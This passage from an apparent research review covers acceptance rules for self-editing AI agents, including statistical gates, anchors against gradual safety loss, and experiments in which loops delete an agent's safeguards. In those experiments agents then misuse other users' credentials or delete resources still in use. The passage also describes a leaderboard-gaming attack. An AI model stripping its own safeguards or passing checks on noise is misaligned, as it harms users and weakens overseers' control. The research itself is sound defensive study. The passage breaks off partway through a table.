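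It is less clear whether lock-in blocks real improvements. In a separate set of runs, mostly with 256 selection items, the share of rewrites that beat the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61 per cent in the first generation to 1.7 per cent in generations 11 to 20. On held-out items the share fell only from 50 to 16 per cent, which suggests that the loops missed some improvements. But most of these apparent improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, about the standard error of the held-out measurement. The share of rewrites with larger improvements fell from 32 to 2.3 per cent, almost as steeply as the share that beat the incumbent on the selection set.

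Lock-in may be useful when most rewrites are harmful. In one small comparison on TREC, Hu and Tang drew a new selection set every generation, so the incumbent did not keep a lucky score from an earlier set. The loops then adopted 33 changes instead of 16, but gained only 14.4 points on held-out data instead of 21.3. Each condition had only three runs, and the runs with fresh items also produced fewer usable rewrites, so the difference may have another cause. The inflation is well established, but no experiment has isolated its effect on which candidates a loop accepts.

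### Keeping an honest record

Reusing a test also lets later candidates gradually adapt to its particular items, because each result influences what the developer or model tries next. Larger gaps between scores don't solve this problem. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) warned in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that this adaptation easily leads to overfitting, and they gave a method for reusing a test set safely.

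In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a simpler method for machine learning competitions, where teams submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder publishes a new score only if that score beats the team's previous best by a required margin. Otherwise it shows the old best, so small lucky differences give the team no information. With a required margin of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the published score can improve at most about 100 times, however many entries the team submits.

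Blum and Hardt prove that, with high probability, the published best score differs from the true best among the entries by at most the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of entries and n is the number of test items. Because k appears only inside the logarithm, the error grows very slowly with the number of entries, even if each entry depends on all the earlier results. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow with √(k/n).

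Blum and Hardt demonstrated this with an attack that needs no skill at the task. The attacker submits random yes-or-no answers, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. On a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden answers, the combined entry appeared much better than chance, but it did no better than chance on new items. The Ladder's published score had only a small bias. A practical version of the Ladder sets the required gain at one standard error of the difference between two entries. Blum and Hardt describe this version as a heuristic that lacks the same guarantee.

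The Ladder also helps explain why reused tests often cause less trouble than theory allows. A developer who checks only whether a new version is clearly better than the old one is, in effect, already using the Ladder. However, its guarantee covers only the accuracy of the record, so a new record may not be a real improvement.

### Testing each change

Newer methods apply statistical tests to the changes themselves. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) treats each decision as a series of bets on test items where the candidate and the incumbent get different results. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and always bets half of it on the candidate. Wealth grows by half when the candidate is right and the incumbent wrong, and shrinks by half in the opposite case. The loop adopts the candidate if wealth reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6), but a candidate with one early loss needs ten wins.

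If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, these bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, even though the test stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The limit applies to each candidate separately, so a loop that tests 100 such candidates could still adopt up to five on average. The limit also assumes that the candidate does not depend on the items used to judge it, which is no longer true when a loop reuses its test.

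Shawn tried PACE on small Qwen models that edited their own prompts. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction that the loop could remove. PACE removed it and changed nothing else, while 30 to 42 per cent of the changes that greedy acceptance adopted brought no real gain. In another experiment, with noisy answers and no large improvement available, greedy acceptance adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE adopted fewer than one. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy under greedy acceptance, although Hu and Tang found no such degradation in their pre-registered runs. PACE can also miss real gains. When the available improvement was about 18 points, PACE achieved 14 on average, while greedy acceptance achieved all 18.

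*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) counts how many test items a change fixes and how many it breaks. A setting, λ, determines how many fixes make up for one broken item. SAGE accepts a change only if the fixes exceed λ times the breakages, an exact binomial test finds that luck alone would rarely produce this balance, and the share of previously solved items that the change breaks stays below a cap. With λ at 1, five fixes and three breakages are not enough, because eight fair coin flips give at least five heads 36 per cent of the time. Eight fixes and no breakages would occur by luck only 0.4 per cent of the time.

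Wang and colleagues tested SAGE on agents that edit a document describing how they work. In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, changes broke the same share of solved items or a smaller one under SAGE than under keep-if-better acceptance, and final scores averaged 8.7 points higher. Comparing fixes and breakages item by item accounted for 6.2 of those points, before the researchers added the significance test. The keep-if-better rule had also performed unusually badly on some benchmarks, breaking up to 46 per cent of solved items, and the comparison has no error bars. These limits matter because the result seems to conflict with Hu and Tang's finding that stricter rules did not help over whole runs. Like PACE, SAGE limits errors in one comparison and gives no guarantee for a whole run on a reused test.

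### A guarantee for the whole run

REUSE provides that guarantee. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, every change REUSE accepts during a run really improves average performance. The two main conditions are that the test set is independent of everything used in development, and that the system proposing changes learns only which candidate won, if any, and not scores or individual results.

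These conditions make it possible to count the ways in which earlier decisions could have shaped the current candidates. Before round t, with p changes accepted so far and K candidates per round, there are C(t−1, p) × K^p possible histories, where C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose p rounds out of t−1. REUSE divides the permitted error α among all of them, so each comparison gets

δ = α ÷ [t(t+1) × (p+1)(p+2) × C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1)].

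The standard of evidence therefore rises during the run, and rises faster as the loop accepts more changes. Suppose α is 0.05, K is 8, and half of δ goes to deciding whether to accept changes (the rest goes to estimating the total improvement). A candidate that breaks nothing then needs to fix 11 items in the first round, and 48 by the fiftieth round if three changes have been accepted. With 2,000 test items and different results on 15 per cent of them, the smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect rises from about 3.3 to 7.0 points. This rise is deliberate and is meant to keep lucky results from accumulating, but it also makes small real improvements harder to accept later.

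Sun and colleagues tested REUSE in 30 runs of 200 rounds, in which a language model proposed changes to a program that classifies forest land. With 2,000 test items, greedy acceptance adopted 75 changes that brought no real improvement, almost a fifth of those it accepted, while REUSE adopted no such changes. Both methods ended with nearly the same improvement, 7.04 points for greedy acceptance and 7.02 for REUSE. A rule that divided the permitted error equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons also avoided false acceptances, but gained only 2.35 points. It required at least 15 fixes from the first round, whereas REUSE is more lenient early, when large improvements are easiest to find.

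In this experiment, as in Hu and Tang's, a stricter rule did not produce a better final system. It did avoid the false steps along the way, which matters if users receive every accepted version.

### Reliable tests and unscored safety

PACE, REUSE and the Ladder protect the average score or the record of it. SAGE also limits how many test items a change may break, but it cannot detect changes in behaviour that no item tests. Suppose a change makes an agent 5 points more accurate but also stops it asking for confirmation before it deletes files. If the test measures only accuracy, all four methods could accept the change without making a statistical error. Shawn acknowledges that PACE's result is limited to what its test set covers, and Sun and colleagues leave safety measures to future work.

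Adding safety items to the test reliably helps only if the rule checks them separately from the average, as Hamm and Zhang's does. A more precise test can even reduce safety, as happened when a larger comparison by So and colleagues let agents drop a safeguard.

Requiring stricter evidence could still help safety indirectly. Each accepted change may remove some protection that nobody measures, and a loop that adopts one change has fewer chances to lose protections than a loop that adopts twenty. None of these experiments measured safety, so the size of this benefit is unknown. It would also shrink as proposals improved, because a reliable test accepts more changes when more of them really raise the score.

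## How small permitted losses add up in one category

An acceptance rule that scores safety separately from average performance also needs a baseline for the safety score. Many self-editing agents use the current version's score, so a new version must be nearly as safe as the one it replaces. But each accepted update resets the baseline, so small permitted losses can add up to a large one over a whole run.

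### The TAME rule

Hamm and Zhang describe most acceptance rules by four settings, whose initials give their model its name, TAME. These are the tolerance, the anchor, the required gain (their "margin") and the evaluation data. Tasks fall into K categories, and some of these can be safety tests, such as refusing harmful requests. A version h has a true score s(h) between 0 and 1 in each category, and u(h) is its average over all categories. The loop sees only estimates of these scores. It replaces the incumbent h with a candidate h′ if the estimates meet two conditions:

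u(h′) − u(h) ≥ required gain, and

s(h′) ≥ anchor − tolerance, in every category.

The first condition always compares the candidate with the incumbent, while the second compares it with an anchor that depends on the type of check. An incumbent check uses the current version's score in each category, and a start check uses the first version's. A record check uses the highest score any accepted version has reached, so its anchor can rise but never fall. Without the second condition, the rule tests only the average, as PACE and REUSE do.

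The guarantees also hold only if the proposing system cannot adapt to the evaluation data. This requires either fresh items for each decision or, as in REUSE, a hidden test that reveals only the decision.

### Fourteen small losses

Suppose an agent is scored on two equally weighted categories, safety and task performance, and the loop measures both exactly. The tolerance is 0.05 and the required gain is 0.01. Each update lowers safety by 0.05 and raises task performance by 0.07, so the average rises by 0.01 and the update passes an incumbent check.

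| Accepted updates | Safety | Task performance | Average | Average the next candidate needs | Safety the next candidate needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 14 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.15 |

Each update raises the performance bar and lowers the safety bar. After fourteen updates, safety has fallen from 0.90 to 0.20, although every update stayed within the permitted loss. A check against the starting safety score would accept the first update, which lowers safety to 0.85, but reject the second, which would lower it to 0.80.

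Safety stops falling only when task performance can't rise any further. In a two-category chain like this one, each update has to raise task performance by the tolerance plus twice the required gain. A higher required gain therefore protects safety by leaving room for fewer updates. If the required gain were 0.05, each update would have to raise task performance by 0.15, the loop could accept only six updates, and safety would stop falling at 0.60. Regression checks in current use often have a required gain close to zero, which allows a category to lose most of its range.

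The start and record checks give the same results in this example because safety never rises above its starting level. They differ when a category improves before it declines. In another of Hamm and Zhang's examples, the tolerance is 0.02 and one category first climbs from 0.50 to 0.80. Each of the next 25 proposals would lower it by 0.019 and raise the average by 0.008. The incumbent check accepts all 25, and the category ends at 0.325. The start check accepts 16 and leaves the category at 0.496, just below where it started. The record check accepts one and keeps the category at 0.781, but the final average is 0.458, compared with 0.578 under the start check and 0.650 under the incumbent check.

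### Why a fixed anchor limits the loss

Measurement error loosens the limit, but only by a fixed amount. If every estimate is within ε of the true score, the error can count twice, as it does when the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces an evaluator: once in the first version's estimate and once in the current version's. Under a start check, every version in the run therefore satisfies

true score now ≥ true score at the start − tolerance − 2ε.

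For example, suppose the tolerance is 0.02 and ε is 0.05. The first version has a true score of 0.80 but a measured score of 0.75, and a candidate with a true score of 0.68 has a measured score of 0.73. The candidate passes, and the category has lost 0.12, the most the limit allows. Later updates can't add to this loss, because the loop still compares them with 0.75. The record check gives the same limit relative to every earlier version in the run, since its anchor never moves down.

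The required gain similarly protects the average. If it exceeds the largest error in the estimated average gain, every accepted update raises the true average, so the loop can never return to a version it has replaced, and the average needs no separate anchor. The required gain does not protect individual categories, as the fourteen updates show.

These guarantees hold with high probability, but they are useful only when the tests are large. Hamm and Zhang derive ε from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. With six categories, 100 items in each and 300 decisions, ε is about 0.24. A tolerance of 0.05 then guarantees only that no category falls by more than 0.54. With 20,000 items per category, that limit drops to 0.08.

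### Bio-creep in drugs and medical software

Medical statisticians call the same problem bio-creep. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one. If drug B passes against drug A, and drug C then passes against B, C may be noticeably worse than A. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine prevention, recommends basing the permitted loss at least partly on the original drug's trials against a placebo, so that the standard does not drop from one drug to the next.

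Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this risk for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was considering letting manufacturers update such software under rules agreed in advance, without a new review for each change. The researchers simulated several automatic approval rules. Each had a tolerance of 0.05 on both sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears.

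In one simulation, every proposed model was 0.025 worse than the current one on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each proposal. Both measures fell from about 0.79 to 0.72 after roughly nine updates when the approval rule compared each proposal with the last approved model, but stayed at about 0.78 when it used the first model as the reference.

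In another simulation, proposals improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The first model was a poor reference there because it was so weak that almost any proposal could beat it. The rule based on the first model ended at 0.75, and the rule based on the last approved model ended at 0.80. TAME's start check is less prone to this problem, since a candidate must also beat the incumbent's average. Feng and colleagues had the most success when they compared each proposal with every model approved so far, much as a record check does. This kept both measures at 0.78 in the first simulation and 0.80 in the second. It did not work when the patient population changed so much that the models' ranking kept shifting.

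### Incumbent, start and record checks in simulation

Hamm and Zhang compared the three anchors in simulated loops where they knew the true scores. Each loop had six categories, with starting scores between 0.20 and 0.60. In one problem the loop switched skills on or off, in another it tuned the system in small continuous steps, and in a third it edited a list of rules. Each run made 300 decisions, with 100 test items per category and a tolerance of 0.05. All runs except those using plain keep-if-better also required a gain of two standard errors. They counted a category as lost if its true score ever fell more than 0.2 below its starting level.

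They also varied the conflict between categories, which is how much a change that helps some categories hurts others. The table gives the results for the strongest conflict, with 500 runs for each rule and problem.

| Rule | Skills: runs losing a category | Skills: average gain | Tuning: runs losing a category | Tuning: average gain | Rule list: runs losing a category | Rule list: average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
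| Keep-if-better | 98% | 0.19 | 40% | 0.44 | 58% | 0.25 |
| Average only | 82% | 0.12 | 27% | 0.35 | 25% | 0.10 |
| Incumbent check | 58% | 0.08 | 20% | 0.35 | 24% | 0.10 |
| Start check | under 1% | 0.02 | under 1% | 0.31 | under 1% | 0.05 |
| Record check | under 1% | 0.02 | under 1% | 0.23 | under 1% | 0.03 |

With the incumbent check, 15, 8 and 5 per cent of runs on the three problems had lost a category after 100 decisions, and 58, 20 and 24 per cent had after 300. With the start and record checks, the figure never exceeded 1 per cent. The three checks differed only in their anchor, so this is good evidence that the moving anchor caused the extra losses.

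Larger tests did not prevent these losses. In a separate set of runs, Hamm and Zhang set the required gain high enough for their guarantees to apply. Under the incumbent check, the largest loss in any run was 0.11 with 300 items per category and 0.50 with 20,000. Under the start check, the largest loss with 20,000 items was 0.07. A larger test can confirm smaller improvements, so the required gain fell from 0.110 to 0.014, the loop accepted more updates, and more losses added up. Across all the rules in these runs, none of the 608,743 accepted updates lowered the true average.

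A developer could instead keep the incumbent as the anchor and set the tolerance to zero. This lost a category in at most one run in 500, but under strong conflict it gained only 0.00, 0.14 and 0.01 on the three problems, less than the start check with a tolerance of 0.05. A test with no tolerance rejects many harmless candidates. A candidate truly as good as the incumbent in all six categories would pass all six comparisons only once in 64 tries if each were an independent coin flip.

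Under moderate conflict, the incumbent check lost a category in 28 per cent of runs on the skills problem, 6 per cent on the rule list and none on the tuning problem. These percentages are not estimates for real agents, because the researchers chose how strongly the categories conflicted and generated the edits at random.

### Prompt editing with a real model

Hamm and Zhang also tested the rules on the language model Qwen3-4B, which both solved the tasks and rewrote its own prompt. The six categories were addition, multiplication, greatest common divisors, least common multiples, counting animals' legs and simple geometry. The researchers picked these because improving one often hurt another. Of 100 sample edits, 66 raised the average while lowering some category by more than 0.05. They ran each rule 15 times, with 50 decisions per run, and scored every prompt the loop adopted on 500 separate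 items per category.

Without a category check, 13 of 30 runs lost a category at some point, seven under keep-if-better and six under the average-only rule, but all 13 had recovered by the final prompt. With a start or record check, none of 30 runs lost a category at any point.

Geometry was the lost category in 12 of the 13 runs. In one of those 12, the first accepted edit raised the average from 0.39 to 0.61 while geometry fell from 0.29 to 0.08. The damaging prompts stayed in use for 1 to 21 of the 50 decisions, and later edits brought the category back above its starting level.

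The incumbent check also lost no category in its 15 runs, but the runs were too short to show whether its losses would have added up. It accepted about four edits per run, and four losses of 0.05 total 0.20, which only just reaches the threshold. In seven of the 13 runs that lost a category, the damage came with the first accepted edit, when the incumbent was still the starting version. The experiment therefore supports checking each category separately, but the support for a fixed anchor comes from the proof and the simulations.

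### What the checks cost

Protecting individual categories reduced the average gain somewhat in the prompt-editing runs. Keep-if-better raised the average by 0.44, the average-only rule by 0.40, the start check by 0.37, and the incumbent and record checks by 0.34 each. Under the record check, though, no category fell more than 0.2 below its own best level, which happened in 4 of 15 runs under the start check.

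For any single decision based on the same estimates, the start check accepts every candidate that the record check accepts, and the average-only rule accepts every candidate that the start check accepts. A stricter anchor therefore makes the loop more likely to stall because no available edit can pass. On the skills problem with strong conflict, the start check accepted essentially nothing even when it used the true scores, because every useful edit took some category too far below its starting score. The record check can stall sooner because each improvement raises the anchor for later edits. A lucky score could also set the record too high, so Hamm and Zhang placed the anchors one standard error below the estimates in their practical experiments.

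Setting the required gain too high can limit improvement. In another experiment, the loop started from a strong prompt with little room for improvement. In 7 of 10 runs without a required gain, the average fell by more than 0.02 at some point. Requiring a gain of one standard error prevented this in all 10 runs, and the final improvement was almost the same, at 0.034 compared with 0.037 without a required gain. Requiring two standard errors reduced the improvement to 0.013, and 2 of the 10 runs accepted no edits.

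Better proposals can recover much of the lost performance. In the simulations, a search that drafted 16 edits at each of ten steps and submitted only the best result gained 0.28 in 100 decisions on the rule-list problem under strong conflict. The simpler search, which submitted single random edits, gained 0.05 in 300 decisions. Both searches used the start check, which continued to protect the categories. The better search needed about 160 edits and 20,400 rough evaluations for each submission, so it needs fewer decisions but not less computing time.

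How much improvement the checks prevent also depends on how much the categories conflict. With no conflict, all the rules gained about 0.6 on the skills and tuning problems, so the checks did not reduce improvement. When categories conflict strongly, developers could give safety categories a small tolerance and let other categories fall further. Feng and colleagues allow this by defining their tolerance separately for each measure, although Hamm and Zhang's experiments used one tolerance for all categories.

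### Earlier guarantees against a baseline

Researchers developed ways to compare a new system with a fixed baseline well before self-editing agents existed. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes a method that lets the user set a minimum performance and an acceptable chance of error, δ. The method uses a fifth of the data to find one promising policy and the rest to test it. It returns the policy only if a cautious estimate of its performance reaches the minimum, and otherwise returns no solution. Testing only one policy matters because testing two on the same data could double the chance of approving a bad one.

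The method can also be run repeatedly, and the risk of error adds up with each run. The 2015 paper put the chance of any error over k repetitions at no more than 2δ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to kδ. With a δ of 0.05, the corrected limit reaches 100 per cent after 20 repetitions, so it no longer guarantees anything.

Seldonian algorithms, which take their name from a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, extend this approach to any undesirable behaviour that a user can measure. In the form that Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed, the user defines a quantity g for each behaviour, which is positive when there is too much of it. The algorithm must then satisfy

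probability(g ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

for each behaviour separately, so good performance elsewhere can't make up for a violation. They tested this on simulated insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes, where the constraint was that a new treatment must not cause more low blood sugar than the initial one. A standard algorithm often proposed treatments that did, even though its reward included a penalty for low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial treatment with three to six months of data.

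*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies this design to language models. Its method uses one part of the data to choose a candidate model and another to calculate a cautious upper limit on unsafe behaviour. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but can't regulate one that a different algorithm trained. TAME's guarantees apply to a candidate from any source.

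These methods certify one returned solution at a time. If a developer repeats them with the same fixed minimum, that minimum cannot fall. But if each new version becomes the next baseline and each step permits a small loss, the losses can add up, as they can under TAME's incumbent check. If each step instead requires proof of no loss, it can go wrong only through statistical error, which the kδ limit covers.

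*Goedel Machines* required a formal proof before each change. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a statistical test of whether the change improves average performance over the current system. It allows the k-th test an error probability of δ ÷ [k(k+1)]. With a δ of 0.05, that is 0.025 for the first test, 0.0083 for the second and 0.00045 for the tenth. These probabilities add up to at most 0.05 however many tests follow, so the chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement is at most 5% over a whole run.

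In one demonstration, Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier in two rounds. The first candidate improved accuracy by about 12 points and passed. The second looked 0.4 points better during development but showed no gain on 25,000 fresh draws from a separate pool of images, so the system kept the earlier version. In a simpler numerical problem, a small screening test accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5 per cent of runs, while the full method did so in none of 2,000. But the full method needed about nine times as many evaluations, and an ordinary 5 per cent test for each candidate did equally well with fewer.

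With enough test data, the Statistical Gödel Machine could accept all fourteen updates in the example above. Each one really raises the average, so none counts as an error, although together they lower safety from 0.90 to 0.20.

### What the categories leave out

A start or record check protects only what its categories measure. If the tests cover refusals and arithmetic, an agent can become more flattering or more careless with private data without failing either check. Thomas and colleagues describe the same limit for Seldonian algorithms, which do not prevent undesirable behaviour the user never considered.

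A category score can also mask a large loss, as an overall average can. Suppose a refusal score averages ten equally common kinds of harmful request. If refusals of one kind fall from 90 to 40 per cent and the others stay the same, the category score falls by only 0.05, which is within the tolerance used in the simulations. Splitting the category would expose the loss, but each new category needs its own test items and makes a good candidate more likely to fail by chance.

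The scores must also mean the same thing throughout the run. If a judge's scores differ from the intended standard by up to β, the permitted loss grows by 2β. If nobody knows how biased the judge is, the guarantee puts no known limit on the loss measured by the intended standard. Even with an unbiased judge, none of the three anchors can stop a loss of redundancy that leaves every category score unchanged.

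## How redundant safeguards disappear without visible harm

A system can lose safeguards without any change in its category score, because designers often use several safeguards against the same harm. Safety scientists described this problem in ferries and spacecraft long before AI agents began to edit their own instructions.

### Pressure towards the boundary

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes daily work as movement within limits. A company that spends too much goes bankrupt, and staff who do too much become overloaded, so managers press for efficiency while workers look for easier methods. Both pressures push the work towards a less visible limit, beyond which it is no longer safe. People constantly try small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules, and the pressures turn these into a steady drift. *Modeling Rasmussen’s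 Dynamic Modeling Problem* later reproduced the drift in a computer simulation based on this account.

Overlapping defences, which engineers call defence in depth, should make this drift less dangerous, but they also hide it. If two barriers separate a fault from an accident, breaching one has no immediate visible effect, so nobody learns that the system has moved closer to an accident. Rasmussen therefore expected such defences to decay wherever cost pressure dominates. Whether one person's shortcut is safe also depends on which defences other people have already breached. Before a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, the people responsible for its design, cargo, passengers and timetable were each trying to save time or money, and none could easily see the combined effect.

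The space shuttle *Challenger* is another example. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint in the shuttle's booster rockets, and on several flights hot gas eroded the first ring. The second ring held each time, according to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, and NASA waived its O-ring requirements instead of stopping flights to redesign the joint. NASA then judged new damage against the damage it had already accepted, much as an incumbent check compares each new harness with the last accepted one. On an unusually cold morning in January 1986, gas escaped past both rings and seven astronauts died.

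In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan (2015) calls this gradual acceptance of warning signs the normalisation of deviance. Psych Safety's summary of the book, also titled *The Challenger Launch Decision*, emphasises that it did not require anyone to break a rule.

### Counting the protection that remains

So and colleagues looked for a similar process in agents that edit their own harness. Their main environment is AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which an agent does tasks for one user and keeps notes of login details. In a trap task, the note for the relevant app holds another user's working password, which the task never requires. The starting harness has four written safeguards:

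- owner labels, which put a user's name on every note
- a matching rule, which lets the agent use a noted login only if it matches the user's own
- an account check, in which the agent confirms whose account it has opened
- a general warning never to use other people's credentials

A program records any use of another person's account, without relying on an AI judge. The researchers call a harness protected if misuse occurs in at most 5 per cent of trap runs. They tested all 16 combinations of safeguards to measure redundancy, meaning the smallest number of further deletions that would push misuse above that limit. The table shows some of the results for their main model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

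| Safeguards in the harness | Trap runs with misuse | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0% | 2 |
| All except owner labels | 0.8% | 1 |
| Owner labels and matching rule | 0% | 2 |
| Owner labels only | 0% | 1 |
| Matching rule only | 0.8% | 1 |
| Account check and warning | 5.8% | Unprotected |
| Warning only | 17% | Unprotected |
| None | 69% | Unprotected |

Redundancy is not the same as the number of safeguards. The owner labels and the matching rule are each enough alone, so a harness with only those two has a redundancy of two. A harness with three safeguards but no owner labels has a redundancy of one. (The account check looked weak partly because the program counted the check itself as a use of the other person's account. Without that count, it is enough alone, and the full harness has a redundancy of three.)

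A deletion is masked if the harness is protected both before and after it. An agent could delete the warning, the account check and the matching rule one by one, and misuse would stay at zero while redundancy fell from two to one. Deleting the owner labels as well would raise misuse to 69 per cent.

Masked deletions caused new misuse in 1.6 per cent of trap tasks, compared with 42 per cent for deletions that left the harness unprotected. If a gate tests 40 tasks and about four of them are traps, it has about a 6 per cent chance of detecting a masked deletion (1 − 0.984⁴).

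### Deletions that pass by luck

The researchers ran 411 self-improvement loops under ten gate rules, in AppWorld and in the simulated operations service. In 393 of the loops, they planted the edits, so that each generation proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard. The gate then compared the old and new harnesses on a fresh batch of tasks, and if it accepted the new harness, that harness replaced the old one. Most loops ran for eight generations.

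A greedy gate accepts the new harness if it solves more tasks in the batch. A paired gate looks only at tasks that one harness solves and the other fails, and accepts the new harness if chance would rarely produce such a balance in its favour. Because a masked deletion adds almost no harm, both gates decide almost entirely on task success. If the deletion raises average success by g, the batch has n tasks, and the difference per task has a standard deviation of σ, the strength of the signal relative to the noise is

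z = g × √n ÷ σ.

A greedy gate accepts the deletion with a probability of about Φ(z), the share of a standard normal distribution below z. A paired gate that allows a 5 per cent error accepts it with a probability of about Φ(z − 1.645).

So and colleagues borrow two terms from population genetics. In drift, deleting the safeguard hardly affects task success, so noise determines whether a gate accepts the deletion. The formulas give an acceptance probability of about 50 per cent for a greedy gate, or somewhat less because it rejects ties, and 5 per cent for a paired gate. In selection, deleting the safeguard actually raises task success, and both gates become more likely to accept the deletion as the batch grows.

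AppWorld was a case of drift, because the safeguards hindered the main model little. Greedy gates accepted 48 per cent of the proposed deletions, and paired gates accepted 4 per cent. Five of the six greedy loops ended unprotected, four of them with no safeguards left, while all six paired loops stayed protected. Losing the safeguards did not improve performance on fresh ordinary tasks, of which the final greedy harnesses solved 35.8 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the starting harness.

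The gates that considered only task success accepted 32 masked deletions. In the 114 trap tasks that accompanied those decisions, none of the new harnesses caused harm that the old one had avoided, so the test batches showed no sign of the lost protection. Hu and Tang's experiments showed that noise can raise the recorded bar without any real improvement, and in these loops it also removed protection.

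A significance test slows drift but doesn't stop it, because every generation is another chance for a false acceptance. Under the paired gate, the projected probability of an unprotected harness is 19 per cent after 64 generations and 77 per cent after 200. The test also rejects many real improvements. It accepted an edit worth 7.5 points in only 8 per cent of decisions, compared with 96 per cent for the greedy gate.

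### Why a larger test can remove more protection

In the simulated operations service, a trap task tempts the agent to delete something still in use. For the main model, only one of the four safeguards, a rule to ask the owner before deleting, was enough on its own. When the agent had three steps per task, the safeguards used up a large share of them, and a paired gate left 7 of 12 loops unprotected, while a greedy gate left 11 of 12 unprotected.

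With four steps, the safeguards did not lower task success, so the experiment could set the loss from one of them by keeping the owner silent on a chosen share of tasks. An agent that waited for permission failed those tasks. When the safeguard lowered task success by 0, 3, 8, 15 and 32 points, the paired gate left 0, 0, 1, 6 and 4 of six loops unprotected, respectively.

Those tests used 40 tasks per batch. With 20 tasks per batch, all six loops stayed protected when the safeguard lowered the solve rate by 15 points. Suppose deleting the safeguard lets the agent solve an extra 15 per cent of the tasks and doesn't make it fail any it solved before. The new harness then passes the significance test only if it solves at least five tasks that the old one fails. A batch of 20 contains three such tasks on average and at least five about 17 per cent of the time, while a batch of 40 contains six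 on average and at least five about 74 per cent of the time. The researchers' simulator had predicted about two unprotected loops with the smaller batch, so it was probably a little lucky that all six stayed protected.

The simulator predicted that protection would start to fail at a penalty of about 20 points with 20 tasks, 9 points with 40 and 3 points with 120. With 120 tasks, five of six loops lost protection at a penalty of 3 points, and five of six did at 8 points. With 40 tasks, no loops had lost it at 3 points and one had at 8. However, the 120-task batches drew repeatedly from a pool of 60 tasks, and counting each task only once would have reversed four of the ten acceptances. These results therefore support the direction of the effect better than the exact figures.

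Better measurement of performance can worsen the erosion of safeguards by confirming the small but real gain from dropping one. In Hamm and Zhang's simulations, larger tests also let more category losses build up.

This doesn't make small tests or greedy gates safer in general. Greedy gates left between three and five of the six loops unprotected at every cost tested. A high required gain should block an edit that only deletes a safeguard if that safeguard lowers the score only slightly. But an edit that also makes an unrelated improvement could still pass.

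So and colleagues recorded 177 predictions, writing them down before each round of experiments. Of these, 113 were right, nine were partly right, 49 were wrong, and six could not be scored. Half of the 14 predictions behind the main claims held, and none of the misses reversed a claim. The researchers arrived at the idea of drift after predicting selection in AppWorld and failing to reproduce it. The batch-size predictions are more convincing because the researchers fixed them before those loops ran and all of them held.

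### The same harness with another model

Whether a safeguard is redundant depends on the model as well as the harness. In one AppWorld loop, a gate rejected any harness that caused new harm in the batch. The gate still accepted three deletions, which left only the matching rule. The final harness led to misuse in 2.5 per cent of trap runs with DeepSeek and 57.5 per cent with Qwen3-30B, a weaker model.

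DeepSeek could use the owner labels or the matching rule interchangeably, while Qwen3-30B depended mainly on the labels. Qwen3-30B misused credentials in 2 of 200 runs with the labels and at least one other safeguard, in 9 of 40 with only the labels, and in 89 of 200 without the labels. Changing the model can thus disable several safeguards at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

The researchers compared final harnesses that were all still protected with DeepSeek. With Qwen3-30B, the harnesses from gates without a significance test led to misuse in 30 per cent of runs, compared with 0.4 per cent for those from the paired gate. With two stronger models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, the gap was only 2.5 percentage points.

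The large effects are poor estimates of the usual risk. Qwen3-30B solved only about 5 per cent of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so a developer would have little reason to choose it for this work. Stronger models also avoid some harms without written safeguards. In a simulated shop, DeepSeek asked for confirmation before all 136 changes to customer records, even after the researchers removed the instruction to do so. In a privacy simulation, the agent leaked nothing in 72 runs. Losing redundant safeguards matters most when a model that needs written rules to behave safely, and follows several that overlap, is replaced by one that follows fewer of them.

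### What a harm test can detect

A developer could test every new harness for harm as well as performance. The table compares gates, each tested in six AppWorld loops. Every loop started from a harness with a redundancy of two that solved 40 per cent of ordinary tasks. The middle three gates add a harm test to the greedy rule.

| Gate | Loops left unprotected | Average final redundancy | Misuse under Qwen3-30B | Ordinary tasks solved |
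|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% | 36% |
| Rejects new harm in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% | 41% |
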